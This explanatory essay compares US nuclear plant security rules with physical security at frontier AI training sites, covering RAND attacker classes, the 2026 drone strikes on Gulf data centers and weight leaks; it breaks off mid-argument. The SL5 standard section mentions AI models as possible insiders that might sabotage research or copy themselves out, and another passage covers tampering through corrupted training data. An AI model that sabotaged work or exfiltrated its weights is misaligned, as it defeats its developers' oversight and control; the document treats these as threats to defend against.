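# Physical security for frontier AI training sites: what nuclear site protection offers

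## What is a training site, and how are nuclear sites protected?

Physical security for frontier AI means protecting the buildings, machines and staff behind the most capable current AI models. A training site is a very large data center, including its power and cooling, where a company trains and stores one of these models. No US agency licenses such sites, and the company largely decides how well to guard them.

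Civilian nuclear plants are under much heavier security regulation than training sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant, describes the attacker the plant must be able to defeat, and sends inspectors to check. The company that holds the licence, known as the licensee, must protect the site to keep its licence. Nuclear plants and training sites are very different technically, so any decision to apply one's protections to the other has to start from what each site holds and what could go wrong there.

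### Model weights and the training cluster

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly correcting it. The finished file, called the model weights, contains what the model has learned, so whoever copies it has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organization RAND (2024), focuses on this file because it is the product of the computing, data and improvements in method that make a frontier model expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, and RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would still need chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture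 (the layout of the network before training starts), which RAND considered harder to keep secret than the weights.

The file's large size also helps the defender. An engineer can memorize an algorithm and leave with it, but nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers. For that reason, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes weights as "uniquely defensible assets".

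A training cluster produces the weights. It consists of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI arithmetic, wired together so tightly that they act as one computer. A frontier cluster has tens of thousands of them or more. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a cluster operates during training. Fast memory beside the chips holds the training data, the weights and the gradients, which are the corrections that each round of training applies to the weights. The chips exchange these corrections constantly. The cluster also saves frequent checkpoints, or snapshots of the work, because at this scale some piece of hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failure can halt a run of several weeks. The site therefore holds the weights both in the memory of the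 working chips, spread across the cluster, and in storage.

The heavy traffic between chips is a strong reason to keep them close together, and it explains how one site can hold both the cluster and the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the top operations of leading states. Their draft would make this practice a requirement by placing every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those used for training, in an enclave within a single facility. They concede that this may make it infeasible to spread one training run over several locations. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the concentration of value at such sites, which hold infrastructure, weights, proprietary algorithms and training data, unprecedented.

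This concentration is limited, though, because a company that sells access to its model has to run the weights wherever it serves customers, which need not be where it trained them. A training site can be the only place that holds a model's weights for a while, but it seldom remains the only one.

### Three harms to an AI site

An attacker could steal the model's weights, destroy the equipment, or tamper with the model. Theft gives another party a working copy, though the owner still has the original. Damaging the chips, or the power and cooling they depend on, stops the work. Tampering means secretly changing the model, its data or the machines that train it, so that the model performs worse or serves somebody else's purposes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists much the same threats: theft, malicious modification and sabotage.

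Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, sort the field by the three classic aims of information security: confidentiality (preventing theft), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping systems running). Physical destruction fits a little awkwardly under availability, since their example of an availability threat is a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system without physically damaging it.

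Writers on AI security have not given the three equal attention. RAND's study covers only theft and excludes integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is neglected, and that market forces already protect availability because every outage costs the company revenue. Their argument about availability is surely right for ordinary outages, but it is less convincing for deliberate destruction by a foreign state. The country could then lose much more than the company, which has a commercial reason to insure only against its own loss.

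The distinction matters in practice because protection against one harm can do nothing against another, or make it worse. A spare copy of the weights in a second building limits the loss if the first building burns, but it is also one more copy to guard. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one selection of US intelligence building standards where the only concern is theft of weights and cryptographic keys, and a different selection where sabotage is also a concern. Walls and guards help least against tampering. Banerjee and Aarne regard corrupted training data as the main route for tampering, and much of that data comes from outside the site. They therefore treat secure infrastructure as one of four defenses, along with audits of the data, audits of the finished model, and monitoring of the model in use.

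### Two harms to a nuclear site

US nuclear rules are narrower. The *Purpose and scope* section on physical protection in the Code of Federal Regulations covers radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of special nuclear material. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act against a plant or its material that could expose the public to radiation. Diversion is the removal of material by people who were authorized to handle it.

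The harms a nuclear site must guard against depend on what it holds. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covering 2025, every nuclear power plant must guard against sabotage. Only two sites under NRC oversight, both fuel factories, must also guard against theft and diversion: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. These "Category I" facilities handle material usable in a weapon, which the rules define as plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel falls well below that enrichment. The exception among power plants is any that uses fresh fuel containing plutonium, which must protect that fuel against theft too.

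This makes the usual picture of nuclear security a slightly misleading guide for AI. A power plant has fences and armed guards to prevent destruction and its consequences, while the study that started much of the discussion of AI security was about theft. The two fuel factories are a closer comparison for protecting model weights. Tampering has no close nuclear counterpart. Nuclear rules cover interference with computers as another way of causing the same physical harms, but they don't address a reactor that runs normally while secretly being used for someone else's purposes.

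### How the protection works

NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, describes three nested areas at a US nuclear plant. The owner-controlled area is the large outer ring, where visitors may notice little besides signs. The protected area is inside it and has a fence, detection systems and armed officers, and everyone who enters passes through screening. The vital area is the innermost, behind locked and alarmed doors, and contains the reactor and its safety systems, the control room, the pool for used fuel and the main alarm stations.

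The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* is stricter about how the areas relate. Vital equipment must be kept in a vital area, and every vital area must be inside a protected area, so a person has to pass at least two physical barriers to reach the equipment unless the NRC has approved another arrangement. The licensee must also keep the outer ring under continuous surveillance, a stricter requirement than the fact sheet suggests.

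Barriers alone stop nobody for long. The same rule obliges the licensee to maintain four capabilities at all times, against any attacker up to the official description that the NRC calls the design basis threat:

- Detect: notice that someone is trying to get in.
- Assess: establish what set off the alarm and whether it is a threat.
- Interdict: put responders where they can block the attacker's way.
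- Neutralize: stop the attacker.

The steps come in this order because guards need an assessed alarm to know where to go, and they must arrive before the damage is done. Barriers help mainly by lengthening the time between the first alarm and the moment when an attacker could do harm, so that people can assess the alarm and respond. This approach assumes that an attack takes long enough for someone to intervene.

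Defending every pump and cable in a power plant equally would be wasteful and perhaps impossible, so plants use target sets to decide what to protect. The NRC defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage, or would drain the used-fuel pool and expose the fuel, unless the plant's operators took extraordinary measures. For example, if two independent systems can each do the same essential safety job, the plant can tolerate losing one but not both, so the pair forms a target set. Defenders prevent the harm if they keep either system working.

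A plant has many target sets, and its defense succeeds as long as at least one item in each set survives. According to the NRC's *Armed Response* page, a plant may therefore protect only part of its vital equipment, if that part is enough to shut the reactor down safely. The licensee must document how it identified its target sets, consider cyber attacks when identifying them, and account for later changes to the equipment.

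This reasoning depends on everyone involved agreeing that core damage is the outcome to prevent, which lets engineers work backward from it. A training site has three outcomes to worry about, and no authority has said which of them counts or how much of it is too much.

### The licence, and who does what

The NRC can require all this because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as codified in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a licence from the Commission. An applicant has to put the physical protection requirements into effect before any fuel enters the protected area. The NRC can therefore refuse a licence before there is anything to steal or sabotage, which gives the applicant a strong reason to cooperate.

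The Commission's power continues after the plant starts up. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* allows it to revoke a licence for a violation of any of its regulations, and to change the terms of existing licences by issuing new rules. After a revocation, it may take back the nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to defense or public safety, it may enter a plant and operate it, with compensation to the owner. The Commission uses lesser sanctions more often, such as notices of violation and fines, but companies that receive them know it also has these stronger powers.

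The company is responsible for defending the site itself. At a power plant, the licensee must keep at least ten armed responders available inside the protected area at all times, and it must notify the police when an attack begins. Local police and the FBI arrive later. As far as practicable, the licensee keeps written agreements with police forces that record their likely response times and capabilities. Another section of the rules, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, lets a licensee rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site if it can still perform the four functions and delay the attackers long enough.

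Government agencies provide the rest of the protection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises the US Congress, the NRC sets security requirements inside the site boundary, while the Department of Homeland Security coordinates the government-wide effort to prevent and respond to attacks. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Security* adds that the agency shares threat information with the FBI, the intelligence agencies and state and local police, and has agreements with the aviation authorities and the North American air defense command for early warning of threats from the air. A private company therefore defends the site against a type of attacker defined by the government until government forces arrive.

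The requirement for ten responders is prescriptive because it specifies the method, while the duty to maintain the four functions is performance-based because it specifies only the result. In June the NRC (2026) proposed to make its physical security rules for reactors more performance-based. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same presidential order.

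Other nuclear regimes divide the work differently. The US Department of Energy owns the sites where the country builds and maintains its nuclear weapons, so it sets the security rules for the contractors who run them, and the sites don't need an NRC licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United Nations, publishes guidance on protecting nuclear material and leaves each country to write it into law. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation approves the security plans of civil nuclear sites and inspects the sites against them, but it gives operators considerable freedom in choosing how to secure their sites.

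No such authority enforces security at AI training sites. NIST's draft is voluntary, and it leaves the perimeter, the building and the power and cooling systems to separate work. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the standard. An AI company could adopt nested areas, the four functions or some version of the target set now, but the obligation to do so and the power to close a site that fails come from a law about nuclear energy. This leaves open which of these parts could work at a training site without a licence, and which would need a substitute for one.

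## Have AI data centers been attacked or robbed?

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and some customers permanently lost the data they kept there. These were general cloud sites, and no report on the strikes describes them as frontier training sites. There is much less evidence of stolen weights. It consists mainly of two old leaks, and an international group of experts knew of no confirmed theft at the end of 2025.

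### The drone strikes of 1 March 2026

Drones damaged three Amazon data centers a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, said that drones "directly struck" two of them in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near the third, in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some places the water used to put out fires did further harm.

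AWS first told customers that "objects" had hit a data center and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The article also reported that around 60 AWS services were down in the region. AWS did not confirm the drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack.

AWS divides each of its data center regions into at least three "availability zones", far enough apart that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this did not work as intended because the strikes took out two of the three UAE zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Banks, delivery companies and payment apps lost service. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet and AWS customer, reported that many of them recovered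 by moving to AWS regions in Europe, the US and Asia. EnterpriseAM had to restore some of its own missing data by hand from local copies.

The drones caused serious local disruption, but an ordinary internal fault in an important AWS region in October 2025 did more widespread damage. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, described both events in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), his written testimony to Congress. He said that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transport, food delivery and financial services after the drones hit. The AWS fault, by his account, lasted less than a day but disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies in several countries, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars.

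The drones' effects have lasted far longer, though. On 30 April, AWS expected to need several more months to restore the UAE region fully, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. By mid-September, AWS could no longer recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The company said most UAE customers had been able to resume work elsewhere, from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

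An AI company would find this kind of recovery harder. A bank's app can run on rented servers in another country, but few places have a spare cluster large enough to resume a training run, even if a checkpoint survived elsewhere.

### Did Iran mean to hit them?

In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two UAE sites. They argue that Iran had hit other Gulf targets fairly precisely and that a data center is a large target. They also cite an Iranian news agency's list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS, but the agency published it after the strikes, so it is weaker evidence of what the commanders intended.

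The physical evidence of deliberate targeting is weakest for the Bahrain site, even though Iran's Fars News Agency singled it out. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Fars said Iran had deliberately targeted the site to learn what part such centers played in enemy military and intelligence work. AWS said only that a drone had struck close by, and Jarnecki and Sylvia attribute the damage to debris.

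The military effect is unknown too. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks, but AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and Kahn found no public information on whether military computing was affected. Montgomery told Congress that the strikes had failed in their stated mission, which goes further than the published evidence. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted any military work. They suggest it had other reasons, such as scaring off investment in the Gulf and making ordinary people feel the effects of the war. If they are right, secrecy about a site's contents would do little to protect it from this sort of attacker, who may care more about who owns it.

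### Later threats and strikes

Around the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies and threatened to hit one of their facilities "for every assassination in Iran". bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists the companies, which include Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia as well as a bank, an aircraft maker and G42, an Emirati AI company. The Guards told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate.

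The next reported strike was on Amazon, which was not among the 18. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report, based on one unnamed source, that the strike had damaged AWS's operations. This fits Markovic's account of a second Bahrain zone failing in April, which took the whole region offline.

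A few days later, Iran threatened a site intended for frontier AI. It said it would "annihilate" Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion data center in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because the Guards had already struck commercial data centers.

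In July, after fighting resumed, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. TechSpot found no independent evidence of the attack. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so the outage was not evidence for or against the claim.

The threats may have affected AI projects even where nothing was hit. In September a forum user reposted the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (BenLurkin, 2026), which cited people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had still not signed its lease at the large Abu Dhabi complex where it was to be the first tenant. The article did not establish that the strikes were the reason.

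Operators responded mostly by moving work and adding ordinary security. AWS advised its customers to leave the affected regions. The security company HiveWatch told Semafor that technology companies had extended security measures to locations around the world, including the US (*Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats*, 2026). Salute, which supplies guards and security equipment to data centers, described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries to Bloomberg Government (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026). Both companies sell security, so they have an interest in reporting strong demand, but demand probably did rise.

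More guards would not have stopped the drones, since the fences, cameras and guards at AWS sites are, as Chan observed, meant to keep out intruders. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, suggested that building in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". Whether a private company should have to resist a foreign military depends on what the official description of the attacker includes.

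### Violence in the US and Europe

The clearest case of violence in the US was against a supporter of a data center. On 6 April 2026, someone shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor who had backed a local project. CBS News reported that Gibson's child was in the house and that a note outside the door read "No Data Centers". The police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident and had not identified a suspect at the time. Opposition to data centers was widespread in the county, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described this as the first time it had turned violent.

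The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reported in November on a more recent case in Arizona, in which a 23-year-old man faced arson, burglary, weapons and criminal damage charges over an explosion at an electricity substation supplying a nearby data center. Prosecutors allege that he was responsible for the explosion and injured himself. This case should not yet count as an attack on AI, because the charges are unproven and someone might attack a substation for reasons unrelated to the data center.

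Most of the other incidents fall short of an attack. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The threats are a reason for concern, but arrests at heated meetings are weak evidence of danger to a building. Thieves have also targeted data centers under construction for copper and other expensive equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *Thieves are targeting AI data center construction sites for copper* (2026). Such theft can delay a project and shows that outsiders can get onto a building site, though these thieves want metal to sell.

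DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* covers a 23 September arson at a station in Poland for Starlink, the satellite internet service. The attack is part of the wider pattern of attacks on communications and is not evidence about data centers.

The Indianapolis and Arizona incidents happened away from the data centers. A nuclear-style perimeter would not have protected Gibson's family, and the utility that owns the substation is responsible for guarding it.

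### Leaked and stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. That finding is now a year old, and it excludes thefts that were unconfirmed or kept private.

Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody needed to get past a fence or a guard. The closest nuclear term for such leaks is diversion. Prosecutions of AI companies' own employees have concerned trade secrets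 other than weights.

These leaks became known because the leakers published the files, so they are a poor guide to the risk at a training site. A foreign intelligence service that copied a set of weights would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the company might not notice, since it would still have its own copy. Even if the company noticed, it might not tell the public. Bloomberg Government counts more than 50 state breach-notification laws that can apply to data centers, but these laws mainly concern personal information, which is not what makes weights valuable.

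The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Physical destruction is much easier to observe, so a list of known incidents will tend to make it look like the larger problem. A company that set its security budget by counting public incidents would probably spend too little on preventing theft.

### The April 2026 hearing

The Gulf strikes prompted the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee to hold a hearing on data centers, telecommunications and satellites on 29 April. The hearing's purpose, according to the committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026), was to examine whether the Department of Homeland Security had the authority, resources and structure to defend them.

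The hearing was largely about which part of the government should be in charge. The US recognizes 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and assigns each a federal agency to help its owners assess and reduce risks. Data centers fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that this arrangement "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk or leading the response to an attack, as CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reported.

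Three of the four witnesses favored some kind of separate status for data centers. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in data centers having their own coordinating council. Montgomery suggested a sector that combined them with cloud providers, and Samuel Visner, who chairs a group that shares threat information about space systems, agreed. The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, who runs a similar group for information technology, took no position on a new sector but told the panel that data centers were already part of discussions on critical infrastructure.

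A new sector would be a modest change compared with nuclear regulation. Arguing for a separate space sector in his testimony, Montgomery said that such a designation is a way to organize the government's support and "is not about regulating the industry". It would not by itself create a licence or an inspector with the power to close a site. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles most of the department's sectors, would probably do the coordinating, but it is short of people. Montgomery cited a 40 percent vacancy rate in key areas at the agency and a proposed budget cut of $707 million. Bloomberg Government reported that a partial government shutdown had halted CISA's work on how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare.

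The comparison with nuclear plants came from former government officials, industry insiders and lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government, not from the hearing. They said companies should rehearse worst cases, review their protections and "perhaps" bring data centers closer to nuclear-plant security. None of those quoted said which nuclear measures they meant or what kind of attacker the measures would have to stop. Bloomberg Government also found no sign that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements for data centers, which leaves companies to decide which measures to adopt and which attackers to plan for.

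## What attacker must a site be able to stop?

The NRC's design basis threat (DBT) defines the attacker that a US nuclear licensee plans for. No agency has published one for AI training sites. The closest substitute is RAND's scale of five attacker classes. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses the top class, an attacker that nuclear rules leave mostly to the government to stop.

### How the NRC writes a design basis threat

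The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Much of the current wording comes from a revision after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In April 2003 the NRC ordered licensees to prepare for a stronger attacker. In 2005 Congress told the agency to write a new rule and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and help from several employees. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) contains the final rule, replies to 919 public comments, and explains how the agency arrived at its description of the attacker.

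Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff periodically review the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. Other federal agencies comment on what the staff want to include. To set the number of attackers, the staff analyzed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the rare very large ones. They compared these sizes with the few known attacks on protected facilities and with terrorist training manuals. The commissioners then vote. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007), four of the five approved the final rule, and Commissioner Jaczko disapproved of part of it.

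The NRC wanted to describe a combined set of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". It did not try to describe the worst possible attack, since people can always imagine a worse one. Much of the argument about the rule has been over the word "reasonably".

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar method to its member countries. A national authority collects what the intelligence services, police and other agencies know about the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible attackers. It screens out those who pose no credible threat to nuclear sites and combines the attributes of the rest into a representative set. Then it adjusts the result for policy reasons, such as how cautious the country wants to be. The government therefore decides how much of the attackers' likely capability its operators must handle.

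### What is public and what is secret

Section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the DBT in general terms, covering the attackers' characteristics, equipment, tactics and mechanisms of attack. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know enough about the plant to recognize important equipment. An insider may help them by giving them information or taking part in the attack. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and may use force, stealth or deception, in one group or several. The section also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack, which the NRC added in 2007.

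The public text leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons. The NRC keeps these details in separate documents, which it bases largely on intelligence and shows only to people who have clearance and need the information for their work. It can revise these documents in response to new intelligence without a long public rulemaking, provided the new details stay within the public rule's scope.

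Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the restricted documents are only guidance and that the public text contains every binding requirement. This is slightly strained, because nobody could work out how many guards a plant needs from the public text alone. But if the details were published, an attacker would know exactly what strength to exceed, and the commenters had no good answer to that.

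The secrecy also limits what AI companies can learn. The public descriptions of attackers who want to sabotage a plant and those who want to steal nuclear material are nearly identical. The NRC has said its guidance for the two differs, but the differences are classified. Outsiders therefore can't see how the agency adjusts its requirements for theft, the threat most relevant to model weights.

Each licensee uses the DBT to write its plans for physical security, guard training and responding to an attack, which the NRC reviews and approves. One commenter wanted a different DBT for each site because locations and surrounding populations differ. The NRC refused because it wants comparable sites to face the same attacker, and it accounts for local differences when it reviews the plans. Inspectors later check whether the site follows its plans, and in force-on-force exercises a mock attacker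 with the characteristics of the DBT tries to defeat the plans. The test is fair because the licensee and the inspectors have agreed beforehand how strong the attacker is.

### Where the licensee's duty stops

The NRC limits the DBT to what a private guard force can reasonably defeat, mainly because the law restricts which weapons guards can use. They can generally use only those available to civilians. Congress allowed the agency in 2005 to authorize better ones, but the most powerful remain reserved for the military and the police. The NRC considered it unreasonable to require a defense that would need weapons the guards can't have.

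A second, older limit is section 50.13 of the regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes as *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. It dates from 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The section excuses applicants for a reactor licence from providing measures "for the specific purpose" of protection against an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The NRC kept this exclusion in its 2026 rule for advanced reactors (CustomsMobile, *Attacks and destructive acts*).

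The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reads the DBT as a description of what attackers can do, whatever their identity, sponsor or nationality. A plant's defenses should therefore be able to stop a small team sent by a foreign government if the team has the abilities in the DBT. The exclusion was mainly meant for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

Some commenters asked the NRC to draw a clear line between the licensee's duty and the government's. The NRC answered that such a line was "neither possible nor desirable". It expects guards to keep fighting an attacker stronger than the DBT, though less effectively, while police and federal forces provide whatever else is needed. Leaving the division unclear is sensible in an emergency, when nobody should stop to ask whose job it is, but less helpful for deciding beforehand who should pay for the defenses.

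### Aircraft, numbers and industry influence

Aircraft caused the most public concern. About 820 of the comments asked for a barrier of steel beams and cables around plants, or something similar, to stop an airliner. The citizens' group Committee to Bridge the Gap had petitioned for this in 2004. The NRC refused to add air attack to the DBT because an active defense would need military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles. It also cited the difficulty of identifying a hostile aircraft in time and the danger to people living nearby.

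The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on the military and aviation authorities to try to prevent an air attack, and on the licensee to prepare to limit the damage from one. From 2002, it ordered plants to plan for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, including ways to keep the reactor and used fuel cool. It rejected steel barriers against aircraft because it considered these measures sufficient. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants had found a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. A 2009 rule also required procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

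The argument over how many attackers to plan for is harder to judge. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for at least 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, and some proposed up to two dozen. The NRC replied that one official US report had treated the hijackings as four separate but coordinated attacks, while the FBI had counted them as one act by four teams. The NRC said it had considered both views in its statistical analysis. That is a fair objection to using 19 as an automatic minimum, but the NRC's number is secret, so the public can't tell from this reply whether it is high enough.

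Critics also suspected that the nuclear industry had influenced the description of the attacker. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had consulted the industry on its draft threat created at least the appearance of industry influence. In its 2007 rule, the NRC confirmed that it had shared restricted drafts with licensees, at the request of the trade association NEI, and with the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It said it did so to help licensees plan their defenses, and that it had considered no private comments during the rulemaking.

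This reply covers only part of the problem. The NRC acknowledged that it had received comments from the industry before issuing the 2003 orders, and the 2007 rule made similar requirements permanent. The agency also denied that cost had shaped the DBT, since the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. "Reasonable" therefore had to mean what guards can legally and practically do, rather than what their employer would like to spend. But even without any industry pressure, the test combines how likely an attack is with whether private guards could stop it. An attack doesn't become less likely because private guards can't stop it. A DBT written this way describes the attacker the licensee has to handle, and the government needs its own plan for attackers beyond that.

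### RAND's five attacker classes

RAND's 2024 study defines five classes of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and a matching security level for each, to give AI companies and governments a common vocabulary for the attackers a company might face. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to a different asset, the methods and know-how behind AI progress.

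| Class | People and time | Maximum budget | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but more access | $1 million | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
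| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with state support | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state support | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets are for a single operation and understate what a state can do, because it may already have tools and access from earlier work. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. A company that stopped at SL4 would be assuming that no leading state ranks the company's model among its few top priorities.

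To construct the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Experts rated how feasible each of 38 methods of stealing weights would be for each class of attacker. RAND then generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it counters. For example, measures against a method available only to states would first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation.

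The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scale is least certain for the strongest attackers. Public cases don't help much, because most of the state operations that the study's national security experts knew about never became public. RAND also cautions that its lists of measures are not a complete standard.

The attacker described in the DBT doesn't fit neatly on RAND's scale. RAND puts well-funded terrorists and insiders in OC3, which would place the DBT somewhere near SL3. But RAND mostly classes attackers by their skill, time and money for stealing information, while the DBT is largely about armed people trying to reach equipment. A site built to SL5 could therefore resist the world's best spies and still not survive drones like those that hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

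The two systems also differ in who chooses the attacker. The NRC chooses for its licensees. RAND's scale helps a company work out what it would need against a given attacker, but leaves the choice of attacker to the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly allow a company to choose differently for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research methods.

### A hostile state as the reference attacker

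Thiergart and colleagues do specify an attacker, using the OC5 definition almost unchanged, including the 1,000 experts and the $1 billion. They are mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research, because its models could then speed up the development of better ones. A rival state would have a strong incentive to steal such a model or stop the company from having it.

The draft covers theft, tampering and loss of availability. The assets to be protected are the weights of the most capable models, the research and software that could help somebody build similar ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the site. The DBT has no equivalent of a protected asset that might help with its own theft. According to the draft, defenses against states should also help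 against insider threats from models, but it leaves specific measures to later versions.

AI companies took part in this work, much as the nuclear industry commented on the DBT. Security staff from frontier AI companies belonged to the task force behind the draft, and its acknowledgments include people from Anthropic and OpenAI. There is little reason to suspect that the industry weakened the description of the attacker, because the attacker described could hardly be much stronger. The companies do influence how the standard is applied, since each one decides which of its models need SL5 protection and none has to adopt the standard.

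### Dividing the work between company and state

I think it is partly reasonable to ask a private company to stop theft by an attacker that nuclear plants may largely leave to the government.

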